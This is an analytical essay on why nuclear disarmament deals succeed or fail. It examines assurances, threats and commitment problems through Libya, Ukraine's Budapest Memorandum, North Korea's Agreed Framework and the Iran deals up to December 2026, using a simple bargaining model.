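A state that disarms under threat may not receive the promised payments, and it may suffer the threatened punishment anyway. An assurance is a promise that a state which complies will receive what it was offered and escape punishment. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that governments neglect assurances. By his count, American national security strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

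In Pauly's assurance dilemma, steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. An army on the border shows that a government is serious about invading if its rival refuses to disarm, but it also leaves the government able to invade after the rival has disarmed. The rival may therefore see no advantage in complying.

The model of bargaining used here leaves out this fear. With the figures of the main example, the paying state gets 7.0 from peace with a disarmed rival and 4.0 from attacking it, so it has no reason to attack. Pauly thinks real governments can end up punishing a state that complied, for several reasons:

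- They may have wanted a war from the start and used the negotiations as cover.
- They may have other demands, and keep the same sanctions in place until the state meets those too.
- They may not control everyone who can inflict the punishment, such as a legislature or an ally.
- They may learn from the state's confession that its program was worse than they thought, and become more hostile.

A government can reduce these fears by tying each punishment to a single demand, keeping potential spoilers out of the talks, and showing the other side how much it already knows. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced demands over both its nuclear program and apartheid. Its leaders saw little point in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid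 sanctions.

Iraq gave up its weapons programs in the 1990s and still faced sanctions. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam Hussein complained that Iraq had carried out 95 percent of what the United Nations demanded and that the last 5 percent might take another ten years. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors, although he expected to be bombed for it.

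Pauly's broader evidence is harder to interpret. He counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs with threats of sanctions or force, of which 15 (about 71 percent) produced some concession, compared with roughly 35 percent for coercion in other areas. But he counts even temporary and partial concessions, and he does not treat the success rate as a test of his theory. He admits that the theory fails in some cases. Iraq let inspectors return in 2002, and Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, although neither had received much assurance.

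It is also unclear how strict the dilemma is. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) argued that the credibility of threats and the credibility of assurances do not always move in opposite directions. His later account of Libya supports this, since he rates both as high by the time of the December 2003 deal.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

Libya began its nuclear weapons program in 1970, the year after Muammar Qaddafi took power. For much of the time after 1986, the United States wanted to remove him, so he had little to gain by giving up the program. The United States also made demands over the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, but American sanctions remained tied to Libya's weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects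 in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Secret talks about Libya's weapons began in March 2003. According to Pauly, Qaddafi feared that a confession would give the Americans a pretext to attack him. The Americans and British kept Israel and the Bush administration's hard-liners out of the talks. In October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but they told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. The next month they gave the Libyans a recording of Libya's nuclear chief talking to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who ran the smuggling network. The Libyans admitted more after each disclosure.

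Pauly thinks this reassured Qaddafi, because he could now confess without revealing much new. But the intelligence proved that he could not hide his program, and George Tenet, the CIA director, hoped this would give the Libyans a stronger incentive to disarm. Nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's archives after the 2011 civil war, and Pauly acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Libya's leaders read some of these signals.

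Qaddafi's reaction to the capture of Saddam Hussein is better evidence for the dilemma. American soldiers found Saddam on December 13, 2003, when the deal was nearly finished. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next. If threats alone had been driving him, he should have hurried to sign. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent half an hour on the phone with him, and Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its weapons programs.

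By September 2004 all the equipment from Khan's network had left Libya. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the following month. It never gave Libya a formal written promise not to attack, although Britain and Libya renounced the use of force against each other's territory or political independence in a joint letter of June 2006.

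In 2011 Qaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising, and American, British and other NATO aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him. Pauly regards this as a broken assurance, because the Americans had spent months persuading Qaddafi that they no longer sought to remove him. The case against Britain is even stronger because of the British letter. Nicholas Miller's 2019 CNAS commentary, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, also lists Libya among the states that Washington punished after they had limited their programs.

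A narrower reading is that Libya gave up its weapons programs in exchange for sanctions relief and diplomatic recognition, and received both. Nobody had promised to stay out if Qaddafi attacked his own people, and the UN Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians. It is reasonable to argue on these grounds that the United States kept its written commitments, but that would not reassure another ruler deciding whether to disarm, since he would care more about surviving than about the exact terms of the deal.

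The 2003 bargain seems to have played almost no part in the American decision to intervene. Pauly compared several participants' memoirs and found no sign that any of President Obama's senior advisers brought it up. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. A government's concern for its reputation cannot protect a disarmed state if its leaders don't consider the earlier bargain when they decide whether to attack.

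### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal remained in Ukraine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ukraine and the Misunderstood Budapest Memorandum* (2014) puts that part at about 1,900 strategic warheads and 2,275 tactical ones, meant for use on or near a battlefield. The tactical weapons went to Russia two years before the memorandum, so the later bargaining was about the strategic force. The strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow controlled their launch.

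Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn this force into its own deterrent. The historian Mariana Budjeryn points out in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that the Soviet Union had designed the force for Soviet purposes. Ukraine could build missiles but lacked the facilities to make nuclear fuel. In the model's terms, Ukraine was a builder that had already covered part of the cost of a usable weapon.

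On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and never to use nuclear weapons against it. They also agreed to consult and, in some circumstances, to seek United Nations help. Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that the political and economic promises mostly repeated the signatories' existing obligations under the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

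Russia broke its Budapest Memorandum promises to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Steven Pifer, who led the American negotiating team, says in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) that Russia "grossly violated" its commitments. According to E-International Relations, Russia claims that it promised only not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons, which the text plainly contradicts. Russia also claims that the assurances did not cover the government that took power in Ukraine in 2014. If that excuse were valid, any signatory could escape its promise by refusing to recognize the other side's government.

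People tend to remember the American and British promises as larger than they were. Neither country promised to defend Ukraine. The English text uses the word "assurances", while the equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean "guarantees". According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, American officials had foreseen the problem. In January 1994 they put a statement on the record that the weaker English sense applied wherever the stronger word appeared.

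Ukraine might have held out for more if it had foreseen Russia's later actions. Pifer has argued that neither the Americans nor the Ukrainians did, though Lawfare disputes this. Either way, the Americans' care over a single word suggests that they would have refused to promise to fight for Ukraine.

Whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine is uncertain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the strategic warheads were of little use against a Russian attack across the border because of the targets programmed into them. That fairly describes the arsenal in 1994, but Ukraine would have had twenty years to change the targets before Russia took Crimea. Russia and the United States would both have opposed that effort.

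Ukraine's case resembles Chadefaux's problem of several rivals. Giving up the warheads satisfied the United States but weakened Ukraine against Russia, which was one of the states that made it promises in return.

### Ways to make the promise last

One remedy is to dismantle in instalments. Suppose the builder takes nine steps, each raising the cost of the weapon by 0.1, and receives an extra 0.1 in the period of each step. If the paying state stops paying, the builder loses 0.1 instead of the 0.9 it would have lost by dismantling everything at once. The paying state will continue as long as it values the remaining steps at more than the 0.1 it could save by defaulting. At the last step it no longer has that reason to pay, so a careful builder might stop before then. As with Fearon's shrinking state, a series of small concessions can still leave a country with nothing to bargain with.

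A builder that stops early retains some latency, which gives the paying state a continuing reason to honor the deal. But a builder with working facilities could also return to the weapon more quickly, and inspectors would have more to watch. Latency protects a builder only if it could finish a weapon before an attack. Libya had failed to build a bomb in 33 years, so keeping its centrifuges would probably not have saved Qaddafi in 2011.

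To settle who goes first, a third party could hold the payment of 0.9 in escrow and release it once inspectors confirm the dismantling, but that party has to be able to resist pressure. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detained Americans, with Qatar overseeing the money. Iran released the prisoners and the money reached Qatar. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, Washington got Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran had used any of them, according to Pauly.

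A third party can also guarantee the whole deal. Barbara Walter, whose work Pauly cites, argues that outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. Such a guarantor is harder to find for a deal with a great power. Ukraine had promises from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Polskie Radio (2025) notes that France and China gave separate assurances. None of them was obliged to fight for Ukraine, and Russia could veto Security Council action. A guarantor is most useful when a breach would hurt it too, and it should not be the state most likely to break the deal.

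Legislation could help a promise survive a change of government. CNAS suggests giving Congress the chance to pass a resolution disapproving a deal, which is easier to arrange than Senate approval of a treaty and would still involve both political parties. Congress had this chance with the 2015 Iran deal, and the United States still withdrew three years later. Laws can also make promises harder to keep, as when Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia in 2017. CNAS also proposes government export credits and guarantees, which are more modest but perhaps more useful because they would bring trade to the state building the weapons sooner.

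The two sides could also build something together that both would lose if the deal broke down. In the example, the paying state gains 0.10 per period by cutting the share of a builder that has dismantled its program. If the builder could respond by closing a jointly owned plant worth more than 0.10 per period to the paying state, the cut would no longer be worthwhile. But the builder would also lose its own income from the plant, so the paying state might doubt that the builder would close it.

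Chadefaux's example of shared control is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created by treaty in 1951. Coal and steel were essential for making weapons, and the treaty placed both industries under a common High Authority that could monitor them and impose fines. West Germany could grow richer without France having to fear that it was secretly rearming. The High Authority had no force of its own. The members also wanted a protected market, an economic incentive that a deal between enemies might lack. They were also rebuilding under American protection, so it is hard to tell how much sharing coal and steel contributed to the peace between them.

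## North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

Two deals between enemies are documented well enough to show which promise failed first. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for reactors, fuel oil and better relations with the United States. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The Agreed Framework collapsed after eight years, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. The United States left the Iran deal after three years. Iran had not tested a nuclear bomb by December 2026, but by then the United States and Israel had gone to war with it twice.

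### What the two sides promised in 1994

By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and it was building two larger ones. Christopher Lawrence, in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), writes that finishing them would have raised output to about thirty bombs' worth a year. That spring North Korea unloaded some 8,000 used fuel rods from the small reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and American officials drew up plans for an attack. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il-sung, North Korea's leader, to accept a freeze while the two governments talked.

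The agreement they signed on October 21 had these main terms:

- North Korea would freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant at once, under inspection, and dismantle them by the time the new reactors were complete.
- The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, with 2003 as the target date.
- Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.
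- The two governments would reduce barriers to trade, open liaison offices and move toward full diplomatic relations.
- North Korea would let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made in the past, but only shortly before the key nuclear parts arrived.

This sequence gave each side something to hold back. North Korea kept its old reactors while it waited for the new ones, and the suppliers could withhold the nuclear parts until inspectors had accounted for the older plutonium.

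### What each side delivered

| Date | The United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 to January 1995 | Ship the first 50,000 tons of oil and ease a few sanctions | Stops its reactor and halts work on the two larger ones |
| 1995 | Set up a consortium, KEDO, to build the new reactors | Signs the supply contract in December |
| 1996 to 2000 | Break ground in August 1997 and deliver oil, often late | Lets Americans seal the 8,000 fuel rods in canisters |
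| 1998 to 1999 | Offer to lift sanctions in return for a halt to missile tests | Fires a rocket over Japan, then suspends such tests |
| June 2000 | Lift many trade sanctions | Keeps the freeze |
| August to November 2002 | Pour the first reactor concrete, then stop the oil | Faces American accusations of secret enrichment |
| December 2002 to January 2003 | Make no further deliveries | Expels inspectors and announces that it is leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
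| 2003 | Suspend work on the reactors | Restarts its old reactor and extracts plutonium from the rods |
| 2006 | Cancel the reactor project | Tests a bomb on October 9 |

South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion, and Japan promised about $1 billion. The United States paid for most of the oil, but Congress was slow to provide the money. The reactors fell even further behind. When KEDO poured the first concrete, the target date was only a year away, and the first reactor could hardly have started before 2008. With the discount factor used in the main example, a payment that slips by five periods loses about 41 percent of its present value. Relations between the United States and North Korea also improved slowly, and neither country opened a liaison office in the other's capital.

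North Korea kept its plutonium program frozen under inspection at Yongbyon until December 2002, but it was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. In a 1992 declaration with South Korea, it had promised not to enrich uranium, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carry out that declaration. When American diplomats told North Korean officials in October 2002 that they knew about an enrichment program, the Americans took the reply as an admission, though North Korea later denied having made one.

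It is less clear how far the program had advanced. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an American intelligence official said the agencies had only medium confidence that a program on that scale existed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

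By stopping the oil to punish a program that was probably still years from producing a bomb, the United States ended the freeze on another that was months from producing bomb material. North Korea could restart the frozen program without much fear of attack, since the United States was about to invade Iraq. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* (2024), which summarizes a discussion among former American officials and other specialists, adds that Washington had effectively ruled out force early on because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and the country already had some plutonium. That account describes 2003 well, but it is hard to reconcile with the attack plans of 1994.

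### Whether North Korea always meant to cheat

Many American analysts concluded that North Korea had only been stalling. It accepted oil while seeking centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network, and for years it had put off fully accounting for the plutonium it had already produced. Others, more sympathetic to North Korea, replied that the United States had also broken its word by delivering what it had promised late.

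Lawrence thinks both sides of this argument overlook how odd it was for North Korea to make light-water reactors one of its main demands. Power stations burning coal or oil would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its grid, and North Korea could not fuel or run the reactors without help from the West. State Department analysts reported in 1993 that conservatives in the regime were warning against this dependence.

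Lawrence thinks the purpose of the reactor project was to create dependence. Construction accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power, so the countries that built the reactors would spend heavily at the start and then need decades of smooth operation to earn the money back. North Korea would need foreign fuel, safety expertise and insurance. If it shut down a reactor to extract plutonium from the fuel, satellites would detect the shutdown and suppliers could cut the country off. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the reactors were meant to "hardwire us all in."

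Building the reactors would have eased the commitment problem. North Korea was giving up its only bargaining chip, so it needed the United States to do something equally hard to undo. Lawrence argues that American critics instead saw the reactors as a bribe, which made the project politically difficult to finance. As the project stalled, North Korea lost its best evidence that the Americans meant to stay involved.

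The choice of reactors is evidence for this reading, but it is also consistent with North Korea wanting to delay. North Korea did not have to let inspectors examine its past nuclear work until the reactors' nuclear parts were due, so a slow project postponed those inspections. The reactors would also have done little to commit the United States to the deal, because South Korea and Japan were paying for nearly all of them and an American president could walk away without losing much money. Much of Lawrence's support comes from interviews with the negotiators, who have an interest in defending the deal.

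Better evidence comes from North Korea's two large unfinished reactors, which it let deteriorate throughout the freeze and never completed. In 2010 a North Korean official told an American visitor that their fate was to "degenerate to heaps of scrap metal." A government that was only buying time would probably have protected its main source of future plutonium.

North Korea seems to have kept the central part of the bargain while secretly pursuing enrichment in case the rest fell through. The American side was already late on its commitments before the enrichment effort became serious, which most estimates place in the late 1990s. But delivering oil late is a smaller breach than hiding a second route to the bomb, and North Korea's contacts with Khan's network may predate its complaints about the reactors.

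### The limits and rewards of the Iran deal

Iran's main route to a bomb was uranium enrichment, so negotiators judged the deal largely by its effect on breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned all limits. An interim agreement froze most of the program from January 2014. The full deal took effect on January 16, 2016.

| Subject | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | Limit due to end |
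|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges at the enrichment plants | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | January 2026 |
| Highest level of enrichment | 20 percent, until the interim agreement | 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |
| Underground plant at Fordow | Enriching | No enrichment | January 2031 |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | About a year | Shrinking after January 2026 |

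Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, and filled the core with concrete. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily. They could also monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25, which would have made it harder to supply a secret plant. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the parties had to settle the dispute within 24 days.

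The International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly reports up to May 2018 found that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran twice exceeded its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and then sent the excess abroad. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran. The papers showed that Iran had lied about its past weapons research, but they mostly concerned work done before 2004 and did not show a breach of the new limits.

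In return, Iran regained access to its foreign reserves, of which the US Treasury estimated it could freely use about $50 billion. Its oil exports roughly doubled, to more than 2 million barrels a day. Foreign investment disappointed the Iranians because large banks stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions. Iran ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus and had received three when the United States withdrew from the deal. The relief was smaller than Iranian leaders had told their public to expect.

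### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the 2015 Iran deal and would restore its sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it left out Iran's missiles and the armed groups Iran supported. Iran Watch describes the move as an attempt to win a broader deal, and judges that the administration was asking for more than its planned concessions could secure.

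The administration also weakened the effect of sanctions on the nuclear program by imposing them in 2018, while Iran was observing the nuclear limits. Iran then had less to lose by abandoning those limits.

Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve the deal by replacing some of the lost trade. They set up a payments company, which completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods in 2020. A small outside contribution like the one that rescued the deal in the example would not have been enough for Iran, because the Europeans would have had to replace most of its oil income, and their companies would not risk losing the American market.

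Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then broke them in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and then the 3.67 percent limit on enrichment. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 percent, in February it cut back inspections, and in April, after sabotage at its Natanz plant, it began enriching to 60 percent. Iran used each step to press for renewed relief, whereas a builder in the model would have gone straight to building a bomb once the concessions stopped. Iran probably held back because racing to build one would have invited an attack.

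### What expiry dates do to a deal

The expiry dates were a serious weakness, but leaving the deal early did not fix it. In the main example, suppose the limits last ten periods, the concession of 0.40 is permanent, and the builder arms as soon as the limits end. At the outset, the deal is worth about 5.7 to the state making the concession, which is less than the 6.0 it would get from permanent restraint but more than the 5.5 it would get by making no offer.

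A temporary deal loses value as its end approaches. When five periods remain, the paying state can expect only about 5.47 from continuing, so it would rather stop paying and let its rival build. If the rival foresees this, it will start building before the payments stop. With these figures, a temporary deal holds only if both sides expect to renew it.

Supporters of the Iran deal hoped to negotiate longer limits later, once Iran had got used to foreign trade. When the United States withdrew in May 2018, it gave up a good deal of time to bargain, since the limit on centrifuges still had more than seven years to run and the limit on enriched uranium more than twelve.

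The deal's deadlines shaped events even after it had stopped working. Britain, France and Germany had the right to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran until October 18, 2025. They used that right in September, partly because it was about to expire.

### How domestic politics breaks deals

Less than three weeks after American negotiators signed the Agreed Framework, the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Many of them regarded the deal as appeasement, and they attached conditions to the money for North Korea's fuel oil. The Iran deal never had majority support in Congress. In September 2015 the House of Representatives rejected a resolution approving it by 269 votes to 162. In the Senate, 58 of 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two fewer than they needed.

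In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen." When President Biden's negotiators later tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, but Biden had no legal way to give one.

The mathematics of the main example shows how quickly this kind of doubt can make a deal impossible. Suppose that in each period there is a probability q that a new government will take office and stop paying, after which the builder will arm. The price of restraint then rises from 0.40 to

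0.40/(1 − q).

The paying state will not go above 0.45, so a deal is possible only if q is at most one in nine. The American presidency has changed parties six times since the 1992 election, or about once every six years. Not every change of party ends a deal, but if a period is a year, a deal that one party opposes on principle is unlikely to meet this condition.

Such deals are difficult partly because voters can see a concession but not the bomb it prevented. In the example, the state making the concessions gains 0.5 in total from the deal. A political penalty of 0.05 per period for rewarding an enemy is enough to cancel that gain for the leaders who decide.

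Disagreement about a deal's purpose makes matters worse. According to Iran Watch, the North Koreans probably saw the promise of normal relations as central to the Agreed Framework, while the Americans may have treated it as little more than an introduction. In Iran's case, American officials disagreed among themselves about whether the deal was meant to limit a nuclear program or change the whole relationship. Someone who expected friendship would see each new Iranian missile test as a sign that the deal had failed.

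Domestic politics also affect the state with the weapons program. After assassins killed Iran's leading weapons scientist in November 2020, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering uranium enrichment to 20 percent and fewer inspections, over the objections of President Rouhani's government. The collapse of the deal had discredited the officials who argued for it, and Iran Watch notes that hardliners have since gained influence at their expense.

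Making a deal into a treaty would help only to a limited extent, because the United States has also withdrawn from arms control treaties that the Senate had approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Senate approval helps mainly because it forces a president to win over some of the opposition at the start.

### How much time each deal bought

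| Condition | Agreed Framework | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of attack | Strong in 1994, weak by 2003 | Strong enough to discourage a dash for the bomb |
| Detection | Good for plutonium, poor for enrichment | Good at declared sites until February 2021 |
| Continued payment | Late from the start, stopped in 2002 | Real but disappointing, stopped in 2018 |
| Domestic support in the United States | Weak from November 1994 | Weak from the beginning |
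| Expiry dates | None for the freeze | Main limits due to end between 2026 and 2031 |
| First major breach | Secret enrichment by North Korea | American withdrawal |

After the freeze ended, North Korea took just under four years to test a bomb. If it had needed the same time from October 1994, it would have tested in 1998, so a rough estimate is that the deal delayed the test by eight years. This probably overstates the delay, because North Korean engineers could keep working on bomb design during the freeze and would have been less ready in 1994. If they had needed seven years from then, the delay would be five years. Famine and economic collapse might also have slowed the program without any deal.

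The effect on the number of bombs was probably larger. If the two big reactors had worked as planned for even three years, they would have produced enough plutonium for about 90 bombs. Iran Watch put North Korea's arsenal at dozens of weapons in 2024, three decades after the deal. The reactors might well have run badly or never started, but the Agreed Framework turned a temporary freeze into the permanent loss of both.

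The limits on Iran's nuclear program held from January 2016 to July 2019, about three and a half years, or five and a half counting the interim agreement. After breaking them, Iran took another 21 months to reach 60 percent enrichment. Without the deal, it could have reached that level at least three years earlier if it had wanted to. Iran has not tested a bomb, so these figures measure the delay to its program, not to a weapon. They also leave out the further years of restraint that the United States gave up by leaving the deal. The original limits would still have barred Iran from holding uranium enriched above 3.67 percent in June 2025.

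### Two attacks during negotiations

The United States and Iran resumed talks in the spring of 2025. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, reports that they held five rounds under a 60-day deadline set by Trump. Israel attacked on the 61st day, June 13, and American aircraft bombed Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow on June 22.

The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also left the inspectors without most of their earlier knowledge of the program. Iran then kept them out of the bombed sites. By November 2025 the agency had made 12 inspection visits elsewhere in Iran, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, had seen no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment and thought all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was still at the bombed sites. In February 2026 the agency could see activity at Natanz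 and Fordow but could not tell what it was for, PBS News reported.

Iran made an offer at new talks in Geneva on February 26, 2026. Officials familiar with the offer described its terms for the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume only to fuel planned research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas and would accept broad inspection. The Association argues that Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, misunderstood the offer and probably led Trump to think Iran was not serious. It also concedes that Iran's reactor plans, which determined how much it would enrich, were likely too ambitious.

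Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had now been attacked twice in nine months during negotiations, which gives states strong reason to doubt any assurance that they will be safe if they cooperate.

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8 and then a 14-point memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on June 17. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, describes the memorandum's nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its highly enriched uranium under inspection. The two sides left enrichment to a final deal, which they were to negotiate within 60 days. Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year pause, while Iran wanted a shorter one.

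The United States agreed to end all its sanctions on Iran and immediately licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21. It also agreed to lift its naval blockade and begin work on a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion, according to Grenada Chronicle's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, complain that Iran gained an economic windfall and gave up little. The oil license rewarded Iran in advance for nuclear limits that the two sides had not yet agreed on, although it lasted only two months and the larger rewards were still to come.

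The nuclear part of the bargain was never really tested, because the ceasefire failed within weeks. The dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, which Iran had closed during the war. The memorandum promised safe passage but did not settle who would control the shipping lanes. Iran fired on ships that ignored its preferred route, and the United States resumed its strikes. Israel, whose forces were still in Lebanon, said that the memorandum did not bind it.

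The Carnegie Endowment had warned in June that the memorandum was too vague, and argued from almost 25 years of nuclear diplomacy with Iran that precise agreements are better, even if they are permissive. The 2015 deal supports this, because inspectors could report exactly how far Iran's heavy water exceeded its limit. Under the memorandum, there was no way to measure whether Iran was making its "best efforts" to keep ships safe.

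### The position in December 2026

The memorandum's 60-day window closed in August without a nuclear agreement. On November 5 a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran had made a new nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). The Iranians had long insisted on sanctions relief and the release of frozen money before any nuclear talks. The Trump administration wanted nuclear concessions first, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). It worried most about Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 bombs after further enrichment.

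Iran had also offered a narrower plan, in which both sides would take steps over two days to reopen the strait and prepare for wider talks. The Levant Files' *Iran Keeps Diplomatic Offer Alive as Trump Rejects Terms* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, confirmed on November 21 that the plan was still available, although Trump had rejected the terms. Iran can now trade the reopening of the strait for an end to the blockade and keep its uranium for a separate bargain.

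American politics now restrains both diplomacy and war. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections. Vance had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks, but on November 12 Trump told him to concentrate on domestic matters. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) also argues that Trump is unlikely to escalate, because members of both parties would object.

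Meanwhile, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors know less about Iran's program than they did before the first attack. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when Israel attacked. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It had also noticed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep most of its enriched uranium.

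*Trump seeks 'permanent' deal to prevent Iranian nuclear weapon* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that on November 21 Trump said he wanted a "permanent" deal that no "incompetent president" could undo. He did not explain how he would bind his successors, which his own withdrawal from the 2015 deal in 2018 had shown to be the hard part. By December 1 he was telling reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Xiong, 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). On December 5 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported him as saying that any deal would have to last, and that otherwise the United States would strike again.

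## Whether paying one state invites others to threaten to build

Other governments watch these deals. North Korea got the promise of two reactors by coming close to a bomb, and Iran got the promise of a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion. Critics worry that other states will try the same thing. Their objection has four steps:

1. A payment for restraint rewards a state for threatening to build.
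2. Other states see the payment and conclude that such threats work.
3. Some of them then threaten to build, although they would otherwise have settled for what they had.
4. These imitators cost the paying state more than the first deal saved.

The deal in the main example is worth 6.0 to the paying state, 0.5 more than letting the rival build. Suppose each imitator would have accepted the ordinary share of 0.30 but now gets 0.40. The paying state then loses 0.10 per period to each imitator, or 1.0 in total. The deal is therefore worthwhile only if the paying state expects fewer than 0.5 imitators on average. If there is only one potential imitator, the chance that it imitates must be below one half, so whether the deal is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the third step is true.

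### When nothing is hidden

Suppose every state knows the costs and odds facing every other state. An onlooker whose weapon would cost 2.0 gets 2.8 from building and 3.0 from accepting the ordinary share. After watching a rival receive 0.40, it can demand the same, but the paying state can safely refuse because building would still bring the onlooker only 2.8.

An onlooker whose weapon would cost 0.9, by contrast, would build if it received only the ordinary share. But that was already true before the first deal, and buying it off saves the paying state another 0.5. A threat's credibility depends on what the threatening state would gain by building, and a payment to another state doesn't change that. With complete information, the payment therefore creates no new credible threats, and the third step fails.

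Payments in nuclear technology are an exception, because help that lowers the receiver's cost of a weapon from 2.0 to 0.9 lets it credibly threaten to build one when it could not before.

### The case for refusing the first demand

Imitation makes more sense if other states are unsure whether the government gives in to threats. Paying the first claimant shows that it can be made to pay, while refusing, even at a loss, may persuade later claimants that it never will. In the example, refusing a serious builder leaves the government 0.5 worse off now but saves it 1.0 for every bluffer who gives up as a result.

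The argument that paying one state invites others to threaten is also the usual argument against paying ransoms, but it is weaker here. A kidnapper who expects no ransom has little reason to take a hostage. A state that can build a bomb for 0.9 still has a reason to build if nobody pays it, because building is worth 3.9 to it and accepting the ordinary share is worth only 3.0. A reputation for refusing to pay therefore discourages states that are bluffing, but states that are serious about building still build.

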